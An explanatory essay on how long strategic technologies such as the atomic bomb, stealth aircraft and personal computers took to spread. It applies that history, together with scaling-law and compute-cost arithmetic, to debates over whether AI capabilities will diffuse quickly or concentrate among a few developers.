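# How long strategic technologies took to spread, and what that suggests for AI

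## What a diffusion lag is and how it is counted

Technologies that shift the balance of power between states, or change how most people work, usually start with one government, laboratory or company and reach others later. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed about four years later, in August 1949. Civilians have never been able to get one. By contrast, civilians were navigating with GPS, the American satellite navigation system, years before any rival state had a complete system of its own. Governments and companies now want to know how long the most capable AI will stay with the few organizations that build it. The historical answer varies widely with the technology and with how the years are counted.

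A diffusion lag is the time between one actor first having a capability and another actor having an equivalent one. It is a rival lag if the second actor is a competing state or company, and a public lag if the second actor is ordinary firms and individuals in general. The atomic bomb's public lag has lasted 81 years so far. One lag can be short while the other is long, because a government may sell a technology to its citizens but deny it to an enemy, or an enemy may steal a technology that citizens cannot buy.

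The use lag is the time between being able to obtain a technology and using it effectively at scale. Economists separate arrival from use by plotting how much of a technology each country uses over time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but they sit further to the right where the technology came late and lower where people use little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, applies this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and treats the sideways and downward shifts as separate quantities with separate causes.

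An older measure combines the two. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, so its lag was 13 years. A third of the countries in the sample had fewer computers per head in the early 2000s than the United States had in 1981, the year IBM released its first PC. Most of those countries had some computers, but not many. This measure still leaves out whether owners did anything useful with the machines, which is harder to measure but ought to be part of a use lag.

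### Choosing the dates

Comin and colleagues date the personal computer from 1973, when someone first built a computer around an Intel microprocessor. Companies were selling ready-made machines to households by 1977, a public lag of four years. By the US Census Bureau's count, just over half of American households had a computer in 2000, a lag of 27 years. If the capability that matters is electronic computing in general, the count would start with ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished for the US Army in 1945. The lags would then be 32 years to the first household sales and 55 to half of all homes. Even that start date is probably too late, because British codebreakers had an electronic machine, Colossus, running in 1944, which the government kept secret until the 1970s.

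These figures are all correct, but they suit different purposes. A government worried about misuse should care about the first sale, because one determined buyer is enough to cause harm. An economist interested in productivity should care about the year when ownership became normal. Quoting only one figure can mislead readers unless the writer explains what it measures.

The large datasets have the same problem. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated 41 years for 31 technologies. The economists infer most of these arrival dates from the bend in each country's adoption curve rather than observing them. Fink and colleagues accept estimates that put a technology's arrival up to ten years before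 its invention, and only 57% of their country-technology pairs pass the tests for plausibility and precision.

Researchers have to choose when to start counting a lag. Fink and colleagues count from the commercial launch in Norway in 2009 for fourth-generation mobile networks (4G) and find an average lag of two years. For electric cars, they count from a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years, which puts the typical arrival around 2010, when carmakers were starting to sell such cars in volume. Much of the difference would disappear if they counted 4G from its laboratory development and electric cars from their commercial sale.

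The choice of start date matters for the claim, often applied to AI, that technologies now spread much faster than they used to. In this dataset, lags shrink by about 0.9% for each later year of invention among technologies from before 1990, and by 5.7% among those from after it. But the later group consists of three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), all counted from launch, and two of them were upgrades to networks that phone companies already ran. The internet's six-year lag also depends on its start date. It is counted from 1983, when the network's standard protocol came in, and would be 21 years if counted from 1968, when the US Defense Department's research agency awarded the first contract for the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. Some of the acceleration therefore comes from the choice of dates, but probably not all of it. The mobile phone and the personal computer both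 took about 14 years from early technical milestones in 1973, compared with 51 for the telephone and 49 for electricity.

The 41-year lag is an average over 139 countries, most of them outside the rich world. Advanced economies typically adopted decades sooner than the average, so it has little bearing on how long the first serious rival takes.

Stealth, the American technology that makes aircraft hard to see on radar, is the best illustration of rival lags. Brow (2017), *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis by a US Air Force intelligence officer, gives several possible starting points. American officials were confident of their lead by about 1984, the Air Force showed the plane to the public in 1988, it flew in combat over Panama in 1989, and it met real air defenses over Iraq in 1991. The end date is also uncertain. Serbian forces shot down a stealth aircraft in March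 1999, but Brow prefers 2002, when American analysts began publishing on the layered defenses that China and Russia were building to keep US forces out. The lead therefore lasted between eight and 18 years, depending on the dates chosen. Both end dates mark when somebody could counter the aircraft, and China did not fly a stealth fighter of its own until 2011, so a lead can lose most of its value well before the diffusion lag is over.

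### What the historical sample leaves out

Lists of past lags include only technologies that someone was able to write about. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 inventions into secrecy, about one in every 25 patent applications, in fields from radar to cryptography. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that new technical terms from the titles of these patents seldom appeared in print until the war was over, so the orders seem to have worked. He could study these patents only because the office lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945. The patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, stayed sealed, and Gross left them out of his sample because their history was so different. The office issued another 1,171 secrecy orders between 2005 and 2015, and average lags leave out any inventions still under such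 orders.

Most scholars had believed that military technology spreads less readily than civilian technology. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, tested this by counting how often later patents cited each of 17,735 inventions, 2,112 of them military, from the 35 organizations that file the most military patents. He found no significant difference between the military and civilian inventions. This is good evidence about published military patents, but it can't settle the question for the inventions that armed forces most want to keep secret, because those never enter the sample. A citation also doesn't show that another country has the weapon.

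Unfinished lags cause a related error. A technology that has not yet reached the public has no completed public lag, so an average over completed lags leaves out the longest cases. The diffusion economists also choose major technologies that both rich and poor countries eventually adopted. Both practices make spread look more certain than it was, and leaving out unfinished cases also makes it look faster.

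Famous races distort the sample too. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody won the electricity race or the automobile race in any sense that mattered to the balance of power. A few people got rich, and every developed country ended up with the technology. The essay argues that people remember the nuclear race because the bomb is all or nothing. A country without stealth can still fly planes that are somewhat easier to see, but there is no slightly worse version of the bomb to fall back on. This overstates the contrast a little, since one successful test in 1949 did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal or a reliable way of delivering it. The point about memory still holds, and it matters for counting lags because the runner-up in a race is already spending heavily when the leader finishes. Rival lags from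 races should therefore be short, and they are a poor guide to cases where the rival has not started or doesn't much care.

### How a lag ends

Two lags of the same length can have different causes. In 1961 Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation in California, worked out packet switching, which cuts messages into small pieces and is still used by the internet. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, worked it out independently in 1965, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). The lag was four years, the same as for the Soviet bomb. But the Soviet Union had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, who, by Brow's account, gave it at least two years' notice of the plutonium design.

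When a lag ends through independent invention, secrecy adds little delay, so it is more useful to count the other capable groups working on the problem. When it ends through theft, its length depends on the holder's security and on whether the thief can build what was stolen. The Soviet Union could build what it stole, at great expense, but Brow cites a 1980s CIA judgment that it still depended on Western technology despite decades of heavy spending on its own research.

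Technologies can also spread through open copying. IBM's Ted Codd invented the relational database, which stores records in linked tables and which most businesses came to use. He published the idea while IBM held back for fear of hurting its existing products. Researchers at Berkeley built their own version and gave the code away, and one of them founded a company to sell it, which helped bring the idea to market. The lag depended on the decision to publish and on how skilled the readers were.

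Gifts of technology are the easiest kind of help to overlook when counting a lag. Ruttan (2005), in *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, notes that the first American jet engines drew on British technical assistance during the war. The resulting lag reflects the alliance and is almost no guide to how long American engineers would have needed alone, so averaging it with the lag for the Soviet bomb combines two unrelated things.

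### The terms for AI

AI spreads as a file of numbers, called weights, along with the hardware to run it. Developers produce the weights by training a model, which means running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until it performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model. Producing the weights takes computing power called training compute, and running the finished model takes inference compute. A group that obtains the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, and that cost grows with the number of tasks it wants done.

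A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and offers at most access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. A restricted release gives a model only to selected users, for a time or indefinitely. The public lag is awkward to define for closed models, because a paying customer can use the model but cannot alter it, and loses it if the developer withdraws access. It makes sense to count the date of access separately from the date of possession of the weights, since confusing the two causes a good deal of disagreement about how fast AI spreads.

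The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date, including those that laboratories have not released. The public frontier covers only released models. Outsiders normally see only the public frontier, so they start the clock late, as happened over a longer period with Colossus. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and an open-weight model matches it in December, the lag is six months from release but eleven months from when the laboratory first had the capability. The developer of the open-weight model may also have held its model back before publishing it, which would make the actual lag shorter.

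### Three views of what the lags imply

One view is that AI capabilities will spread quickly, because many groups can invent, buy, copy or steal what the leader has. Kokotajlo (2019), writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a version he had heard several times, in which AI grows across many projects at once, as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, and no project gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest. The opposite view is that capabilities will concentrate, because the most capable models need more compute than most actors can afford and their developers can choose not to share them. A third view is that access will spread widely, but only organizations with the skills, data and money to reorganize around AI will be able to use it well.

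These views differ on whether a laboratory can keep its methods and weights secret from a determined state, and on whether control over advanced chips slows a rival down or mainly pushes it to build its own. They also differ on whether developers will keep releasing strong models, whether those will include their strongest, and how far behind open-weight models are when the dates are chosen carefully. The hardest question is how much a lead of some months is worth, since a short lag could still matter if the leader can do something irreversible in that time.

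## The view that AI capabilities will spread quickly

People who expect AI capabilities to spread quickly argue that a rival can build its own version of a model without stealing it, if the rival knows the result is possible, knows roughly how the leader got it and can pay for the compute. They say that this knowledge leaks within a year or two, and that the compute needed to repeat a given result gets cheaper every year. Some add that the leader's enormous spending buys a smaller and smaller advantage. The evidence for the leaks comes mostly from ordinary industry, while the argument about spending is mathematical and depends heavily on how one measures an advantage.

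### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms, chosen at random from companies that did a lot of research in 13 major manufacturing industries. He found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year of its development.

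These figures are shorter than diffusion lags because a firm that knows how a product works still has to make it. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, measured something closer to the lag itself. They used a 2014 survey of firms in Flanders that repeated Mansfield's questions and also asked about copying. Important information took about 15 months on average to reach competitors, and imitators appeared about 19 months after a product went on sale. They thought digital communication might have sped up leaks since the 1980s, but the figures had hardly changed.

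The averages overstate the case for fast spread. Of the 423 firms in the sample, only 82 estimated how long leaks took and 97 how long imitation took, and firms in test interviews had found the timing questions hard. More importantly, 35% of the firms reported no leak of important research decisions, and 54% said that nobody had copied their products or processes in the previous ten years. The averages leave these firms out, which is the same error as averaging only over completed lags. But the average firm in the sample had 46 employees, and a leading AI laboratory is far more tempting to copy.

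Citations give a slower estimate. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) found that the typical lag before American firms cited one another's work was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. A firm has to learn of the work, build on it and publish before a citation appears, so it makes sense that this takes longer than hearing what a competitor is doing.

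*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) provides the best evidence that lags have shortened. Agarwal and Gort measured the time from commercial introduction until competitors began to enter the market for 46 major products launched in the United States. It averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which eroded the first company's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets.

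Agarwal and Gort measure from commercial launch for every product, so mixed start dates cannot explain the trend. But the study ends in 1986 and covers only products that became important. It also records when competitors first entered the market, and the first competitor's product may be much worse. If AI followed these industrial patterns, a laboratory could expect rivals to understand a new method in about a year and to begin selling something comparable within two to four years. Open-weight models have followed closed ones faster, usually within a year.

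### Why the price of a fixed capability falls

In most of these industries, a company that understood a new product could probably afford to make it. Training a frontier AI model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so cost may keep imitators out even after the ideas leak, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this protection is temporary. She was responding to a proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards against misuse.

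Toner accepts most of their diagnosis, including that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that somebody will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. But she argues that the proposal confuses monitoring the most advanced models with keeping a particular dangerous ability from spreading. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few very large computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any particular level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it, so a government trying to contain one dangerous ability has more people to watch each year. Toner estimates that the hardware needed often shrinks from a world-class cluster to a laptop with a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years.

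She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could monitor large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner proposes instead that society prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Against hacking, this might mean helping power and water companies rework their security and getting the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents. Against biological threats, it might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either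 field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a while, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to offering meaningful help.

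This makes her disagreement with non-proliferation smaller than her title suggests. She supports restrictions that delay the spread by a year or two, and says that many advocates of non-proliferation turn out, when pressed, to want about the same. The dispute is over whether anyone should plan on restrictions lasting indefinitely. She admits that the buffer could be too short if several dangers arrive at once. There might be almost no buffer if a new technique made models that are already public much better at hacking. She does not apply the argument to the risk of AI systems taking control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

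### No equivalent of enriched uranium

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that AI lacks the physical bottleneck that made nuclear non-proliferation at least somewhat enforceable. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, non-proliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The core techniques of AI are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan judge that a determined state can match the most advanced AI systems within months.

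They conclude that a government serious about non-proliferation would have to go much further than it does now. Limiting chip exports would not be enough, because the public can download open-weight models and pay to use closed ones. The government would have to restrict both, by licensing releases and perhaps controlling where researchers may work. Each new model would create pressure for more restrictions. If controls can delay the spread of capabilities by only a few months, they would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

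Kapoor and Narayanan offer a precedent from computer security. Automated tools that find software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these tools and had an advantage because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years went badly, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also accept that attackers can skip the slow reorganization that delays companies adopting AI, so a long delay in business use offers little protection against attacks.

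Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about bottlenecks seems too strong as stated. Advanced chips are physical goods that few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. The claim holds up much better for a capability that is already a year or two old, because by then it takes far fewer chips to reproduce. Their estimate of a few months also partly reflects what developers choose to release. If the leading laboratories stopped selling access to their best models, the public would fall further behind, even if rival states did not.

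Both arguments share a practical weakness, because a buffer helps only if somebody uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think the US government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate, and say its record on resilience so far is underwhelming.

### The "meek models" argument

So far the case covers capabilities that the leaders have already moved beyond. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the bolder claim that developers on small budgets will close in on the leaders themselves. A "meek" model is one trained or run with limited resources.

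The argument starts from a regularity in how language models improve. Researchers measure a model's error, which they call its loss, by how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. As training compute goes up, the error falls along a predictable curve:

error = a + b·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The constant *a* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, since human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error, b·C^(−α), is the excess error. The constant *b* sets its scale, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use a = 1.7, b = 1070 and α = 0.155. With these values, ten times as much compute multiplies the excess error by about 0.7, however much compute the developer started with.

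Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁷ operations and a follower with 10²⁶. The leader's excess error is 0.070 and the follower's is 0.100, a gap of 0.030. If both then use a thousand times more compute, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage, but the excess errors fall to 0.024 and 0.034, and the gap to 0.010. After another thousandfold increase, the gap is about 0.0035. The gap is always 30% of the follower's excess error, so it shrinks toward zero as that error does.

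In the paper itself, the leader's advantage grows every year instead of staying at tenfold, which makes the result more surprising. Each year, better chips give everyone about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute about 2.8 times as effective. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has about 3.9 times as much effective compute as the year before. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends about 3.6 times as much money as the year before, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

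If the leader and the follower both start by spending $1,000, the gap in their error rises from zero to a peak of about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the follower. After ten years the gap has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader is spending about $340 million and the follower still $1,000. The leader has almost no excess error left to remove (0.014), while the follower is still improving quickly.

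No leader could sustain this growth in spending for long, since by the twentieth year it would be spending over $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. But a leader that slows down is easier to catch, and when Gundlach and colleagues stopped the leader's growth after five years, the gap changed little. The timing of the peak is more sensitive to the curve. An older estimate of α, 0.057, moves the peak from three years to about ten.

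Users who only want to run a model catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold each year, the slowest rate in the price data they used. Running a model ten times larger is equivalent to having trained with about 100 times as much compute, so the user soon reaches the best model available. However cheap computing becomes, users can catch up this way only if the developer lets them run that model or a cheaper one distilled from it.

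Their data give mixed support. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) had moved sharply closer to the best models of any price. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or possibly larger. They also warn that the curve describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now rely heavily on training by trial and reward, which can take a model beyond its human examples, and they are unsure whether the result applies there.

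### The same numbers on a different scale

The most important qualification came a year later from the same MIT group, including all three of the first paper's authors. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the convergence depends on the measure. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test scored out of 100 does, the gap must eventually close because both developers are approaching the same limit.

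If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (the proof also requires a technical condition on smooth growth). Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ operations raises that double logarithm by only 0.3 in base 10. Several measures that people care about grow much faster.

The leader and follower from the earlier example show the difference if, for illustration, we treat the excess error as the chance of getting one step of a task wrong. Engineers often count reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and so on. Another natural measure is the longest task, in steps, that a model has an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

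| Compute (follower / leader) | Chance of error per step | Gap in error | Gap in nines | Longest task, in steps | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ / 10²⁷ | 10% / 7% | 3 points | 0.155 | 7 / 10 | 3 |
| 10²⁹ / 10³⁰ | 3.4% / 2.4% | 1 point | 0.155 | 20 / 29 | 9 |
| 10³² / 10³³ | 1.2% / 0.8% | 0.35 points | 0.155 | 59 / 84 | 25 |

The gap in error rates shrinks almost to zero, the gap in nines stays constant, and the gap in task length keeps growing. All three columns are calculated from the same pair of error rates. If the leader also raises its spending every year, as in the original paper, the gap in nines widens by nearly 0.09 a year.

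Fogelson and colleagues apply the same idea to a real measure. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. In Fogelson and colleagues' illustration, a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer both start at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and the second moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed. With their constants, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below three by 2033. By then the frontier model could handle tasks that take a person about seven working years, while the fixed-budget model could handle tasks that take under two working weeks. They call these figures stylized estimates, not forecasts.

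They conclude that the right measure depends on what people want from the capability, and that choosing one is a substantive decision for policymakers. A programmer who gives an AI short jobs and checks each result will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. A programmer who wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible will keep wanting the expensive one. In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so extra strength doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, though it helps a lot against another engine. They expect capabilities to end up concentrated in some fields and to spread in others.

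This distinction supports Toner's argument more than it weakens it. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a pathogen is something like a threshold, and once cheap models cross it, further progress by the leader doesn't remove the danger. Other aspects of harm have no such limit, including how many targets an attacker can hit at once and how quickly they can attack defenders who are adapting. Fogelson and colleagues similarly argue that export controls only delay a rival when a capability has a ceiling, but can preserve a lasting gap when it has none.

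Neither paper proves that capabilities spread quickly. The theorems concern the long run, and a gap on a measure with a ceiling normally widens before it narrows. The gap narrows faster if better algorithms reach everyone, which both papers assume for simplicity. In the $1,000 example, the follower needs about ten years to reduce its excess error to 0.10. It would need about 41 if the leaders kept every algorithmic improvement to themselves and the follower gained only from better chips. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could slow the followers substantially, though they would still catch up eventually on measures with a ceiling. The argument for fast convergence therefore holds only if information leaks from AI laboratories about as readily as it did from Mansfield's manufacturers.

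## The view that AI capabilities will concentrate

People who expect AI capabilities to concentrate can accept much of the case for rapid spread, including that any given capability gets cheaper every year and that ideas leak. But the largest developers get the same savings and can use them to reach capabilities nobody else has. Some add that the leaders keep their best models to themselves and may soon use them to speed up their own research.

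### Cheaper training helps the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as converting money into compute and compute into performance. The first conversion rate improves as chips get better, and the second improves as researchers find better algorithms. The paper calls the combined rate compute efficiency. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

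Rising compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so everyone's best model improves, including the biggest spender's. If a dangerous ability appears at some performance threshold, the biggest spender reaches it first, a mid-sized company later and an individual later still. In an illustration from Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the biggest spender has already reached a second, more dangerous ability by the time the mid-sized company reaches the first.

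Suppose a leader spends $100 million a year on its best model and a follower spends $1 million. Pilz and colleagues report that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Together, these rates make each dollar about 3.6 times as effective every year. The table shows what each developer's training run would have cost in year 0, in millions of dollars, at that year's prices and with that year's methods.

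| Year | Follower, $1 million a year | Leader, $100 million a year | Leader that raises its budget 3.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 360 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 13 | 1,300 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 45 | 4,500 | 190,000 |
| 4 | 160 | 16,000 | 2,400,000 |

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget matches the leader's first model after about 3.6 years, but the leader's newest training run is still 100 times as large as the follower's. The lag is the logarithm of the budget ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by about 1.8 years. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag, but the follower never overtakes the leader.

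The last column is more realistic, because leaders have been raising their budgets. In that case, the follower needs 3.6 years to match the leader's year-0 model, 4.6 years to match the year-1 model and 5.6 years to match the year-2 model. A rival state or a large company can raise its budget too. If it spends a tenth of what the leader spends and increases that just as fast, it trails by only about 11 months. Small developers would therefore fall further behind and capabilities would concentrate in a small group of heavy spenders, but the leader would not necessarily get far ahead of the others in that group.

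These lags apply only to developers who train their own models. The basic model leaves out anyone who rents access to the leader's model or downloads an open-weight one.

### Copied methods and performance ceilings

Critics of this view point out that AI developers rarely keep a good idea to themselves for long. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a leading laboratory made a promising advance and jumped ahead. Other laboratories then worked out the method, copied it and closed the gap.

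The follower in the two-budget example gets every efficiency gain as soon as the leader does, yet it still trails. Copying can't close a gap that comes from spending, but it can greatly shorten the lag. If the leader kept all its algorithmic gains secret and the follower benefited only from cheaper chips, the follower would take about 13 years instead of 3.6 to match the leader's first model. Pilz and colleagues saw developers moving toward secrecy. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023.

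The evidence on copying is mixed. In the newsletter Interconnects, a prominent advocate of open models estimates that they are about six months behind the best closed ones and sees no sign that they are catching up. He is surprised that the gap is not larger, though, because the top three American laboratories have far more resources. Copying is a likely reason that open models have stayed this close.

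A ceiling on performance also erodes a lead, as Fogelson and colleagues showed, but Pilz and colleagues think leaders could sometimes stay dominant anyway. In trading or litigation, the reward goes to whoever beats the opponent, so a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. A leader can also use early profits to build AI into products customers already rely on, as Google did when it put its chatbot into its search engine and office software. And a leader with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model.

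### The cost of staying at the frontier

The 3.5-fold yearly rise in spending in the table comes from *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, and extra spending accounts for most of the rest of the growth.

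Other estimates are lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run costing roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, or about a doubling each year. All these figures are uncertain because developers seldom publish their costs. If leaders only doubled their spending each year, the small follower's lag in the example would grow by six or seven months a year instead of nearly twelve.

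The total cost of running the models also rises every year, which Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes to use growing faster than the price of compute falls. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have far less revenue to reinvest. The Chinese government could make up some of the difference.

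Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta) had used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the rest of the industry. No company can triple or quadruple its spending every year for long, but if these two started with a fifth of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years.

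After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The lag in the last column of the table would stop growing if the leaders' budgets leveled off, so the widening is probably temporary. The lag would shrink only if followers kept raising their own spending, and by then the leaders might already have most of the chips.

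### Models that outsiders cannot use

Comparisons of released models leave out the models that leading developers haven't released. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect such gaps to widen and think developers may never release some of the most important systems. A company whose model can do the work of engineers and researchers has good reason to use it internally and little reason to sell the same help to competitors.

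Several reports from 2026 support this view. In August, an Anthropic risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) described as better than the company's top public model. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had models far stronger than their public ones and were struggling to establish that the stronger models were safe enough to release. Some employees thought the companies should stop releasing new frontier models altogether. The sources were anonymous, but there is public evidence of what such models can do. With help from an unreleased research version of Claude, an Anthropic mathematician worked out an approach to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which leading mathematicians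 had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

Comparisons of released models understate the leader's advantage only if the leader waits longer than its rivals to release its models, and outsiders usually don't know how long either waits. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. Field and colleagues had invited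 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that selling such a model would help competitors. The second most common was scarce compute, because chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make internal use far more valuable than selling access.

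Money was also the main reason to expect release. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories needed to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors wanted growing revenue. This is a serious objection, but a company can sell one model and keep a better one. A PhD student in the same study predicted that developers would train a large model, keep it private and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Anthropic's 2026 figures suggest that a developer can hold back its best model and still earn enough revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and by August the company had a stronger model that it was not selling.

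### AI that does AI research

The concentration argument is strongest if AI can speed up AI research itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the proposal that Toner criticized, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies to design the next generation. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first country to do this might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

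Suppose the leader in the two-budget example used AI to double the pace of its algorithmic progress and kept the results secret. Its advantage in effective compute would then grow about 2.5-fold every year without any extra spending. The example's constant lag depended on everyone benefiting equally from better algorithms, which would no longer be true.

Many researchers doubt that the feedback would be so strong. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that improvements get harder to find, which would cancel out much of the extra effort. Followers can also use AI in their research, including models they rent from the leader.

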